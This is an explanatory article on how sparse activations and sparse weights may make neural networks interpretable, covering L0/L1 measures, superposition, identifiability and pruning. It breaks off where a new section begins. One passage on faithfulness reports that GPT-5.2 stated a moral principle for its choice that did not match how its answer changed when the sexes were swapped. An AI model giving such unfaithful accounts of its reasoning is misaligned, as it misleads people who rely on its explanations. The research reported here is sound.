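# Sparse representations and sparse weights as a way to make neural networks explainable

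## What are sparse representations and sparse weights?

A sparse neural network is one in which most of the numbers in its calculations are zero. The zeros can be among its activations, which the network computes afresh for every input, or among its weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. Engineers have long used these zeros to save time and memory. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, use them to simplify explanations, because a term that equals zero adds nothing to a sum and can be left out of an accurate explanation of it.

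Researchers hope sparsity will make neural networks easier to explain, which is hard largely because the networks have so many connections and functions. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others, and most units seem to serve many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of its work on language models with few connections. A full explanation of even one output therefore has more terms than anyone could follow.

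### Units, layers and weights

A neural network is made of units, also called neurons. Each unit receives a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit that receives 3 and 1 with weights 0.5 and −2 gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. A unit's output is called its activation for that input, and its weights form its weight vector. A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel, and the list of their activations is the layer's representation of the input.

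A factor is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "has wheels". Many papers use the term "feature" instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines a feature as a basic piece of a representation, one that does not break down into simpler independent pieces.

Take an image classifier that decides whether a photo shows a bus. Suppose that the last layer before the output has just four units, and that each stands for exactly one factor. (Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units and are seldom so tidy.) The output "bus" has its own weight vector, with one weight per unit, and its score is the sum of each activation times its weight. For one photo of a bus:

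| Factor | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| row of windows | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| fur | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| grass | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The products add up to 4.65. If the classifier outputs "bus" whenever the score exceeds 1, it labels this photo a bus. The table fully explains this last step because nothing else enters the score. The windows added the most, followed by the wheels, while traces of fur and grass subtracted a little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) traces this way of reading a model from its coefficients back to linear regression. It works well with four rows, but a table with two thousand rows would be too long to be useful, even though it would be just as complete.

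L0 is the number of nonzero entries in a list, and L1 is the sum of their absolute values. The activations above have an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 4.0. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) has the same L1 but an L0 of only 1. L0 matters more to a reader because it is the number of rows left in the table. L1 is useful mostly in training, which can lower it gradually, whereas L0 changes only in jumps. Papers often report sparsity as a share instead. For example, *Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) divides the number of zeros by the total number of entries, separately for weights and activations.

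### Zeros that move and zeros that stay

Activation sparsity means that few units are nonzero on any one input. If the weight vector is still (1.0, 2.0, −1.5, −0.5) but training has pushed the faint activations to exactly zero, the photo of the bus now gives activations of (2.0, 1.5, 0, 0) and a score of 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0. A photo of a dog on a lawn gives (0, 0, 1.8, 1.2) and a score of −2.7 − 0.6 = −3.3. Each explanation has two terms, but the terms differ between the photos, so understanding the classifier on all photos still requires all four weights.

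Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, and they are zero for every input. Suppose the activations are dense again, with (2.0, 1.5, 0.1, 0.4) for the bus and (0.2, 0.1, 1.8, 1.2) for the dog. If the weight vector is (1.0, 2.0, 0, 0), the bus scores 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 and the dog scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is below the threshold. The fur and grass units now have no influence on the output "bus", however strongly they respond, and a person can know this from the weights before seeing any photos.

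*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2024), a study of activation sparsity in language models, also distinguishes activation sparsity from removing weights. Removing weights takes out the same part of the model for every input, while activation sparsity uses different units for different inputs and removes none permanently. According to *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), every neuron is active on some sample, so the sparsity does not come from units that never activate.

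A network with one kind of sparsity does not reliably have the other. In *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2019) trained small networks for simple control tasks and counted how many units were active for both of two different inputs. In one navigation task, the average was 54.0 for an ordinary network and 8.8 for a network trained to have sparse activations. It was 142.5 for a third network, whose training penalised the L1 norm of the weights, so a penalty meant to reduce connections went along with more overlap among activations. By contrast, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and found that sparser weights also made the activations passing between layers sparser. Those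 activations are rarely exactly zero, however, and the study measured their sparsity indirectly, from the shape of their distribution. The two results may differ because a penalty that shrinks weights is much milder than a rule that sets 999 in 1,000 of them to zero. The language models also have a separate rule that keeps only about one activation in four, so they are sparse in both senses.

The word "sparse" is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Luo and colleagues count this design as activation sparsity, while Gao and colleagues call such models weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero, and both descriptions are correct.

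Measuring sparsity also requires deciding how small a number must be to count as zero. Some popular alternatives to ReLU almost never output an exact zero, so Luo and colleagues count weakly contributing units as inactive if skipping all of them together raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by no more than 1 percent. Even in a ReLU model, where exact zeros are common, this rule gave 61 percent fewer active units than a count of nonzero outputs. The rule is sensible for saving computation, but an explanation that omits weak, nonzero units is only approximately true. Nothing is lost by omitting units that output exactly zero.

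### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here means a description of the model that a person can follow and use to predict what the model will do. The description must also be faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the model actually performs.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict form of interpretability called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. This is why people usually call sparse linear models more interpretable than dense ones. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the amount of computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree may have a huge number of branches, yet any single prediction follows one short path through them. Similarly, sparse activations reduce the computation to follow for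 one input, while sparse weights shrink the whole model. Lipton also doubts that any type of model is inherently interpretable, since a linear model with enough terms can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

A weaker demand, and one that is easier to test, is that the explanation should help with prediction. *Forward simulation* means predicting the output from an input and an explanation, in the terms that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) takes over from Hase and Bansal. *Counterfactual simulation* means seeing one input with its output and explanation, and then predicting the output for an altered input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the counterfactual version into a number. An observer predicts the model's answers to altered questions, once without the explanation and once with it, and the score is

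(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, meaning it removed three tenths of the errors. In the study, language models wrote explanations of their own answers, and one case illustrates unfaithfulness. Given a dilemma about a car that must hit one of two groups of four people, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve, so the principle it had stated, though clear, would have misled anyone who relied on it.

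Good prediction does not guarantee faithfulness either. Suppose someone says that the bus classifier works by detecting wheels. This predicts its output well on most photos, because wheels and rows of windows tend to appear together. But the windows carry twice the weight, and a bus whose wheels are behind a wall, with activations (0, 1.5, 0, 0), still scores 3.0. Only an unusual photo like this one reveals that the description doesn't match the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore treat faithfulness as a criterion in its own right. They also argue for grading it by degrees, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any explanation to meet.

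Even a correct reading of a short list of weights can mislead people about the world. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, add that nobody should interpret sparse weights if small changes to the data change which ones are nonzero.

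### Units with several meanings, circuits and ablation

The bus classifier was easy to read partly because each unit had one meaning. Many real units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated factors. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of cats and to images of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more factors than it has units by giving the factors overlapping directions. A zero value for a polysemantic unit is still informative, but a nonzero value doesn't show which factor is present.

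Researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together carry out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. They check what a behaviour depends on using ablation, which replaces an activation with a constant. Setting the windows unit to zero in the first bus photo lowers the score from 4.65 to 1.65. Setting it to its average over many photos, say 0.5, lowers the score only to 2.65, so the choice of constant affects how important a unit appears.

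Ablation works on single weights too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that a weight of zero is trivially interpretable because it contributes nothing. For the nonzero weights, they had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters, then tested the rules on fresh text. The rules held up for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models therefore still lack a reliable short description.

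### Built in or added afterwards

Reading the bus classifier's own weights is an example of intrinsic interpretability, in which a model's builders constrain it so that people can read its parts directly. Ji and colleagues list several other names for this, including "ante-hoc" and "explainable-by-design". Post-hoc interpretability uses separate tools to explain a finished model without changing it. For example, someone might fit a simple model that imitates the classifier on similar photos, then read the simple model instead.

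In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck model passes this test because it first predicts named concepts and then decides from those alone. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active factors. It fails the test, and the survey lists it with the post-hoc tools. It reproduces the activations with some error, so the explanation may be wrong about whatever the error contains.

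Murdoch and colleagues point out that constraining a model leaves fewer models to choose from, which can reduce accuracy, while post-hoc analysis leaves the model unchanged but may describe it badly. Models designed to be interpretable still need analysis. For example, sparsity is built into OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, but researchers still had to search for the circuits after training and work out what they did.

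### Sparse for speed is not sparse for reading

Most work on sparsity aims to reduce computation, not to explain networks. *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (2024) explains that if a fraction λₐ of activations and a fraction λ_w of weights are nonzero, a layer needs only a fraction λₐ × λ_w of its multiplications. Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 2.4 billion parameters in which 93.52 percent of the units in the layers they studied contribute negligibly on a typical piece of text. It ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version. But at that level of sparsity, a layer of 10,000 units would still have about 650 active at a time, too many for a person to interpret together.

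Pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network, can also leave each unit with too many connections to read. Removing 90 percent of a unit's 2,000 connections leaves 200, whereas OpenAI aimed for a few dozen. Pruning for efficiency also keeps whichever weights preserve accuracy, regardless of whether a unit ends up with one meaning. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, found that an image classifier kept the same number of units matching recognisable concepts until more than 90 percent of its parameters were removed. By this measure, pruning up to that point made the network no easier or harder to interpret.

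Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, repeatedly removed the smallest 20 percent of the remaining weights from four image classifiers, retraining after each round. They then drew heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision and measured how much of the heat fell on the object. Scores generally declined. Two of the networks had a "sweet spot" at which accuracy and heatmaps both improved, at 15 and 25.8 percent sparsity, and one had none. Heatmaps are post-hoc explanations and reveal little about how many factors a network uses, so this is weak evidence about whether sparsity makes the network itself easier to understand. It does count against assuming that smaller networks are clearer. Interpretability scores also need to be read with care. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) reports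 that networks with an accuracy of 0.1 percent could still score as highly interpretable, because it was easy to tell which images would activate their units.

Sparsity meant to make a network easier to understand also doesn't make it fast. A model that keeps one weight in a thousand and one activation in four should need about 1/4,000 of the multiplications of a dense model of the same width, because the two fractions multiply. But Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call their weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run.

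## Why would sparsity leave a network with fewer factors?

Photos can show many thousands of different things, but any one photo shows only a few of them. If each unit of a network stood for one such thing, most units would be at zero on any given photo. Researchers who train sparse networks hope the reverse also holds, so that forcing most activations or weights to zero produces units that each stand for one thing. Whether it does depends on other properties of the data and the network.

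### Few factors at a time

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists ten general assumptions about the world that could help a network find the factors behind its data. One is sparsity, the assumption that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one input.

The idea came from research on vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that a small number of descriptors, chosen from a large set, can describe any natural image. Their method, sparse coding, rebuilds a patch of an image I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ. All patches share the same patterns, but each patch has its own coefficients aᵢ. Training lowers the cost

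Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt patch, summed over its pixels. The right-hand term grows when activity spreads over many coefficients. λ sets the weight of that term, and σ only sets the scale. Olshausen and Field tried three choices of S, including the absolute value, which gives the L1 norm, and got similar results with each.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photos of the American northwest. Most of the patterns became short edges with a particular place, angle and width, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. In a more direct test, Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding up a few known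 patterns, and the algorithm recovered those patterns even when they overlapped. This is good evidence that sparsity can find true factors, although the artificial images had exactly the structure that the method assumes.

"Fewer factors" can mean three different things:

- **Factors per input** are those active on one input.
- **Factors per decision** are those that one output's weight vector draws on, across all inputs.
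- **Factors in the whole model** are all those a reader would have to learn about to follow every input.

Sparsity can reduce the number of units involved in each input and each decision while increasing the total number of units a reader must learn about. Suppose a layer must give each of 1,000 objects its own pattern of units that are on or off. If any pattern is allowed, 10 units are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and about five are on for a typical object. If exactly two units may be on, the layer needs 46 units, which form 1,035 pairs. If only one may be on, it needs 1,000. An output that detects one particular object must depend on all 10 units in the dense code, two in the code of pairs and one in the one-unit code.

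The last code is also an example of sparsity going too far. An output for "animal" would have to read from a separate unit for every animal, so the number of factors per decision would go up again. Bengio and colleagues point out that such codes need about as many units as there are cases to tell apart. When several units are active at once, the number of cases a code can tell apart can grow exponentially with the number of active units, because the same units are used in many combinations.

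### Storing more factors than there are units

Ordinary networks can avoid the long list of units through superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this happens in a network small enough to work through by hand. Its input x is a list of factors, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the factors into a smaller number of units, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild them as

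x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one factor, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, counting errors on important factors more heavily.

Take three factors, A, B and C, and two units. Two directions can be at right angles in a plane, but three can't, so the best arrangement for equally important factors is to space them at 120 degrees: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a factor back, the network multiplies h by that factor's direction. Any two of these directions have a product of cos 120° = −0.5, so each factor that is present subtracts half its strength from the readings of the other two. This unwanted effect is called interference. With the biases at zero, the network gives these readings:

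| Factors present (A, B, C) | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one factor is present, the ReLU removes all the interference and the reading is exact. When two are present, both readings are too low, and a weak factor's reading can fall to zero. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the network gives the same output as it would for an input with no factors.

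Superposition therefore works well only if factors rarely occur together. If each of the three factors is present half the time, half of all inputs contain at least two. If each is present 5 percent of the time, only 0.7 percent do. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained networks with two units on five factors of differing importance. With dense data, the network stored only the two most important factors. When factors were absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never benefits from storing more factors than it has units.

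In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of +0.31, which a ReLU doesn't remove. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies such positive products as the harmful ones, because they make absent factors seem present. The toy networks reduced the problem with a slightly negative bias, which cuts off weak readings, and slightly larger weights to compensate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the remaining errors as the distortion that comes with the extra capacity.

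Superposition makes individual units hard to interpret. In the example with three factors, the first unit's activation is A − 0.5B − 0.5C and the second's is 0.87(B − C). An activation of −0.5 in the first unit could mean that B is present or that C is, and an output that depends only on B still needs input from both units.

Sparsity in the data encourages superposition, while penalizing a network's activations to make them sparse discourages it. When Elhage and colleagues added an L1 penalty on the activations to their toy network, superposition disappeared, but the error rose. They interpret the penalty as removing factors below some threshold of importance. A sparse network may therefore have fewer factors overall simply because it has lost some.

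### One weight for each factor

Sparse weights can rule out the arrangement at 120 degrees. Suppose that each factor may have only one nonzero weight, so that it affects a single unit, and that units can't have negative activations. A takes one unit and B takes the other. There are then three options for C:

- **Share a unit.** If C joins B with a positive weight, the unit's activation is B + C, and a value of 0.6 could come from either.
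- **Drop out.** If C's weight is zero, or negative so that the ReLU wipes it out, the network loses C.
- **Get a new unit.** With three units, each factor has its own.

The option that training favours depends on the drawbacks of each. Sharing and dropping both cause errors, while adding a unit makes the network larger. If the designer provides enough units, using a new one is the only option that doesn't reduce accuracy, and this is the main argument for wide, sparse networks.

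The argument requires both that units can't be negative and that each factor has only one weight. If a unit can be negative, it can hold two opposite factors, with B as positive values and C as negative ones, and it fails only when both are present. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks used such opposite pairs over a wide range of data. If units can't be negative but factors can have several weights, combinations of units can still represent more factors than there are units. In an experiment with ten factors and five ReLU units, which form ten possible pairs, each factor was represented by a pair of units once factors were present no more than 4 percent of the time.

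Real sparse networks are much less restricted than the example. Each unit in OpenAI's weight-sparse language models has a few dozen connections, which leaves room for many pairs and triples. Weight sparsity at that level makes superposition harder but doesn't rule it out.

### Why the axes matter

Even a network with enough units for all its factors may not line them up with individual units. In the toy network with no ReLU on its hidden units, rotating the hidden representation changes neither the outputs nor the error. If O is a rotation, then (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW, so W and OW define the same function from inputs to outputs. But the rotation can spread a factor that had its own unit over several. A ReLU on the hidden units removes the freedom to rotate because it acts on each unit separately. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, it led many factors to line up with units, though not all.

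A penalty on activations also removes the freedom to rotate the representation. Suppose "wheels" alone gives the representation (1, 0). A rotation by 45 degrees turns this into (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, but its L0 has risen from 1 to 2 and its L1 from 1 to 1.41. Olshausen and Field likewise note that their penalty is lower for a vector along an axis than for one of equal length between two axes.

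However, sparsity favours the axes on which the data are sparsest, which may not be the ones a person would choose. If wheels and a row of windows always appear together and at equal strength, separate units give (1, 1), with an L1 norm of 2. One unit for the combination gives (1.41, 0), which is sparser, with an L1 norm of 1.41. Elhage and colleagues observed similar merging in toy networks, which stored the sum of two factors when they occurred together and there wasn't room for both. The label of a merged unit would be misleading for a bus whose wheels are hidden behind a wall.

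### When does sparsity recover the true factors?

Suppose a definite set of factors generated the data. The factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly has the same ones, apart from their order and scale. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data can't guarantee this in general. Their theorem concerns two or more statistically independent factors, z, with a joint density ∏ p(zᵢ). For any such z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. A model built on f(z) can generate exactly the same data as the true one, so no amount of data can show which is right. For example, the values of two independent Gaussian factors with equal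 variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

The theorem also covers sparse factors, whose values are nearly always close to zero. The scrambled factors have the same distribution as the true ones, so they are just as sparse. If the process that turns factors into data can be any function, preferring sparse activations is not enough to identify the true factors.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method, and the team found no reliable way to recognise good models without labels. The experiment is only indirect evidence about sparse networks, because the methods encouraged independence among factors, not sparsity. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes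 that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have. A method can still succeed in practice if it assumes the right structure.

**Linear sums.** Sparse coding assumes that the data are weighted sums of patterns, and under that assumption sparsity can be enough. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) considers data made from m patterns, with at most k active at a time. It requires that two different codes of this kind never produce the same data. A suitable random sample of size

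N = (k + 1)/β × (number of ways to choose k patterns from m)

then determines the patterns and the codes, up to order and scale, with probability at least 1 − β. For 10 patterns, two active at a time and β = 0.1, this is 1,350 samples. For 1,000 patterns with ten active it is about 3 × 10²⁵, so the guarantee is of no practical use at that size, although far fewer samples might do. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, provided the codes are varied enough.

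*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) applies sparsity to the weights and uses labels from many tasks. Suppose the true factors are "wheels" (w) and "fur" (f), but a network has learned the mixtures u = w + f and v = w − f. An output that depends only on wheels can still recover w as (u + v)/2, and one that depends only on fur can recover f as (u − v)/2. With dense weights, the mixtures therefore predict as well as the true factors. But each of these outputs needs two weights with the mixtures and only one with the true factors, so limiting the number of weights favours the true factors.

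Their theorem makes this precise. If a shared representation fits every task perfectly, and no task's weights draw on more factors than the task truly requires, then the representation matches the true factors up to order and scale. The activations can be dense and the factors can be correlated. The main assumptions concern the tasks:

- There are infinitely many of them, and each depends on a linear combination of the true factors.
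- Tasks that use the same factors weight them in sufficiently varied ways.
- For every factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others.

The last assumption fails if, say, windows only matter in tasks where wheels also matter. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that some groups of factors would then stay mixed. They tested the method on computer-drawn images of simple shapes, with tasks they generated from the known factors. It recovered the factors well for some strengths of the penalty, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Choosing the strength is hard without knowing the true factors, because how well a model fits new data doesn't show whether its factors are the right ones.

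*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, uses sparse connections between factors over time. It gives the example of a video with a tree, a robot and a ball. Nothing moves the tree, a remote control moves the robot, and the robot can push the ball. A model that mixes the three positions together needs more connections to predict the next frame, so requiring few connections excludes such models. The proof assumes that each frame, apart from noise, fully determines the factors, that their interactions vary enough, and that the pattern of connections distinguishes each factor from the others. In simulations with ten factors, a suitable penalty on connections recovered the factors better than the rival methods did. When the researchers broke one of the assumptions, the penalty usually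 still helped, but less.

Real networks probably don't meet these conditions. An image classifier with a sparse final layer comes closest to the theorem about many tasks, since its classes are like tasks that share one representation. But it has perhaps a thousand classes, not infinitely many, and its labels may not depend linearly on any set of factors. Inside a deep network, each layer feeds further nonlinear steps, which neither of Lachapelle's theorems covers. Nobody has a list of the true factors of photos or text to check against, either. The theorems show that sparsity can determine which factors a model learns when fitting the data alone can't. We need experiments to find out whether it does so in a given network.

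### The argument from short descriptions

Another argument for sparsity holds even if there are no true factors. Among equally accurate descriptions of a network, a shorter one is easier to follow, and zeros shorten a description without making it less accurate.

The saving can be large even when the network has more units. Recording 1,000 dense activations at 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits. For a layer of 10,000 units with 20 active, listing the active units takes about 205 bits and recording their values takes 160, for a total of 365 bits, less than a twentieth of the dense figure. Real savings may be smaller. In Olshausen and Field's experiment, training reduced the average information in a coefficient from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders back to sparse coding. They are meant to achieve the same kind of saving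 in networks that are already trained.

A short description explains nothing if its units have no meaning. A layer could have one unit for every training photo, with only one unit active at a time. The explanation "this is photo 48,211, and photo 48,211 shows a bus" is short and accurate, but it doesn't help predict what the network will do with a new photo. A useful description also needs a glossary of what its units mean, which adds to its length. A unit that responds to both cats and cars needs two entries in the glossary, but a sparsity penalty counts it as one active unit. Because the penalty leaves out the length of the glossary, a low L0 (the number of active units) doesn't prove that a network is easy to explain.

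### Does a readable solution have to be less accurate?

If superposition lets a network store more factors, removing it should hurt performance. Elhage and colleagues expect a large drop for a language model with a fixed number of units, because many of its factors are extremely rare. Facts about little-known people, for example, may matter for less than one in a million pieces of text. They also point out that networks are limited by computation rather than by the number of units. If inactive units required no computation, a network could have a separate unit for nearly every factor.

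Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, looked for interpretable solutions that did not reduce accuracy. They compressed 512 factors into 64 numbers at random and trained a network with one hidden layer to recover the factors. On average, eight factors were present at a time. They called a unit monosemantic (having one meaning) if a single factor accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response when they presented the factors one by one.

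Networks with 1,024 hidden units reached the same error when trained with different step sizes, but their numbers of monosemantic units varied widely. In the most readable network, 503 of the 512 factors had one such unit each and another five had two. Jermyn and colleagues could increase the number of monosemantic units by starting the biases at about −1, so that units stayed at zero unless their input was strong. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well, if it was neither too weak nor too strong.

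The networks steered towards readable solutions had slightly higher error than the others when they had 256 to 512 hidden units, but slightly lower error when they had more than 512, and so more units than factors. The result also depended on sparse data, because monosemantic units became rare as the average number of factors present approached and then passed 64, the size of the compressed input. Even the most readable networks still had about 65 units that responded to many factors at once.

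These findings show that accuracy and readability don't always conflict, but the task was favourable. The network had to output the factors themselves, which suits a layer with one unit per factor. The researchers also knew how many factors there were, whereas a language model's designers don't know how many units would be enough.

Wide layers also take a lot of computation, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it with sparse weights. They chose the connections at random before training and kept them fixed. Even modest sparsity raised the error considerably, and dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. However, random connections are a crude form of weight sparsity. OpenAI's weight-sparse language models instead learn during training which connections to keep.

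## Is sparsity part of the architecture or of the objective?

Jermyn and colleagues chose at random, before training, which numbers would be zero, so sparsity was clearly part of the network's architecture. Most methods let training decide which numbers become zero, and several do this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. That looks more like a new objective than a new architecture. The distinction matters because a network restricted to a simple form and a network rewarded for good explanations can fail in different ways.

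### How training produces zeros

**L1 penalties.** Training minimises

task loss + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where the wⱼ are the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. *Soft thresholding* applies that pull in one move after an ordinary training step. It brings each weight closer to zero by a fixed amount t, and stops at zero if the weight would cross it:

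w → sign(w) × max(|w| − t, 0).

With t = 0.5, the weights (2.0, −1.2, 0.3, 0.1) become (1.5, −0.7, 0, 0). The threshold removes the two small weights but also shrinks the two large ones, which weakens connections that the network needs. Without the explicit threshold, training steps tend to push weights back and forth across zero and leave tiny values that someone has to round to zero.

The L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, shrinks large weights much more than small ones. A single shrinkage step multiplies every weight by the same factor. For example, a factor of 0.8 turns the weights (2, −1.2, 0.3, 0.1) into (1.6, −0.96, 0.24, 0.08), none of which are zero.

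**L0 penalties with random gates.** An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every nonzero weight, whether the weight is 0.1 or 2.0, so it doesn't push the remaining weights toward zero. But the number of nonzero weights changes only in jumps, so the penalty provides no useful gradient for training. Searching over every choice of which weights to keep is impractical because n weights allow 2ⁿ choices, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 weights.

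Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, got round both problems by multiplying each weight by a gate, a random number from 0 to 1. Each gate has a learned setting, log α. During training, the program draws a random number s between 0 and 1, with high draws more likely when log α is high. It then stretches the draw and clips it:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

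Draws of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1. The clipping produces exact zeros, and the smooth dependence of s on log α gives training a slope to follow. The loss then charges for the expected number of open gates:

task loss + λ Σⱼ P(zⱼ ≠ 0).

With the constants that Louizos and colleagues use as an illustration, a gate with log α = 0 is open 77 percent of the time, and one with log α = −3 is open 14 percent. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that training adjusts α but not the constants that shape the distribution. After training, a fixed formula replaces the random draw. It sets the second gate to exactly 0, which removes its weight from the model.

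Louizos and colleagues wanted networks that were faster and generalised better, not readable ones, so in their experiments each gate controlled a whole unit and all its weights. Suppose two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them. Removing half the units in each layer leaves 2,500 weights, but each remaining unit still has 50 connections. Removing the same number of weights evenly across all the units would leave 25 connections per unit. Both networks are 75 percent sparse, but the second has half as many connections to read at each unit.

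Other researchers have since used the gates to make models easier to interpret. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses them in networks that predict how a material responds to deformation. It argues that L0 is preferable to L1 because L1 penalises the size of parameters, not their number, and many active parameters can make the learned law hard to interpret even when it predicts well. The method draws random gates only in the first pass, then uses the fixed formula.

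A rule can also set the number of nonzero weights directly. Keeping the two weights largest in magnitude from (2.0, −1.2, 0.3, 0.1) gives (2.0, −1.2, 0, 0), without shrinking the two it keeps. In OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues apply such a rule to every weight matrix after every training step, and gradually reduce the number of weights it keeps. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept.

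A fixed limit guarantees how many weights remain, whereas a penalty sets only how much they add to the loss. A soft threshold of 0.5 would remove all four weights in (0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and none in (2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8). Keeping the two largest would leave two weights in each list, even if none were needed in the first or all four were needed in the second.

**Activation functions that output zero.** Zeros in the activations can come from the function that each layer applies to its sums. If a layer's four sums are (2.0, −1.2, 0.3, 0.1), ReLU gives (2.0, 0, 0.3, 0.1). A top-k function keeps the k largest values, so with k = 2 it gives (2.0, 0, 0.3, 0), or (2.0, −1.2, 0, 0) if it ranks them by absolute value. As with weights, the number of zeros can be fixed or variable. Top-k fixes it, while ReLU lets it vary from one input to the next.

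Smoother functions only approximate this. The gated units common in language models multiply each value by a learned number between 0 and 1, which can bring the value close to 0 but never exactly to 0. SoLU, a function designed for interpretability, similarly makes strong activations suppress weak ones without setting them to exactly 0.

### Rewarding the explanation instead

All the methods above limit the form of the computation. An objective-based method instead produces an explanation of the network, scores how good that explanation is, and trains the network to improve the score.

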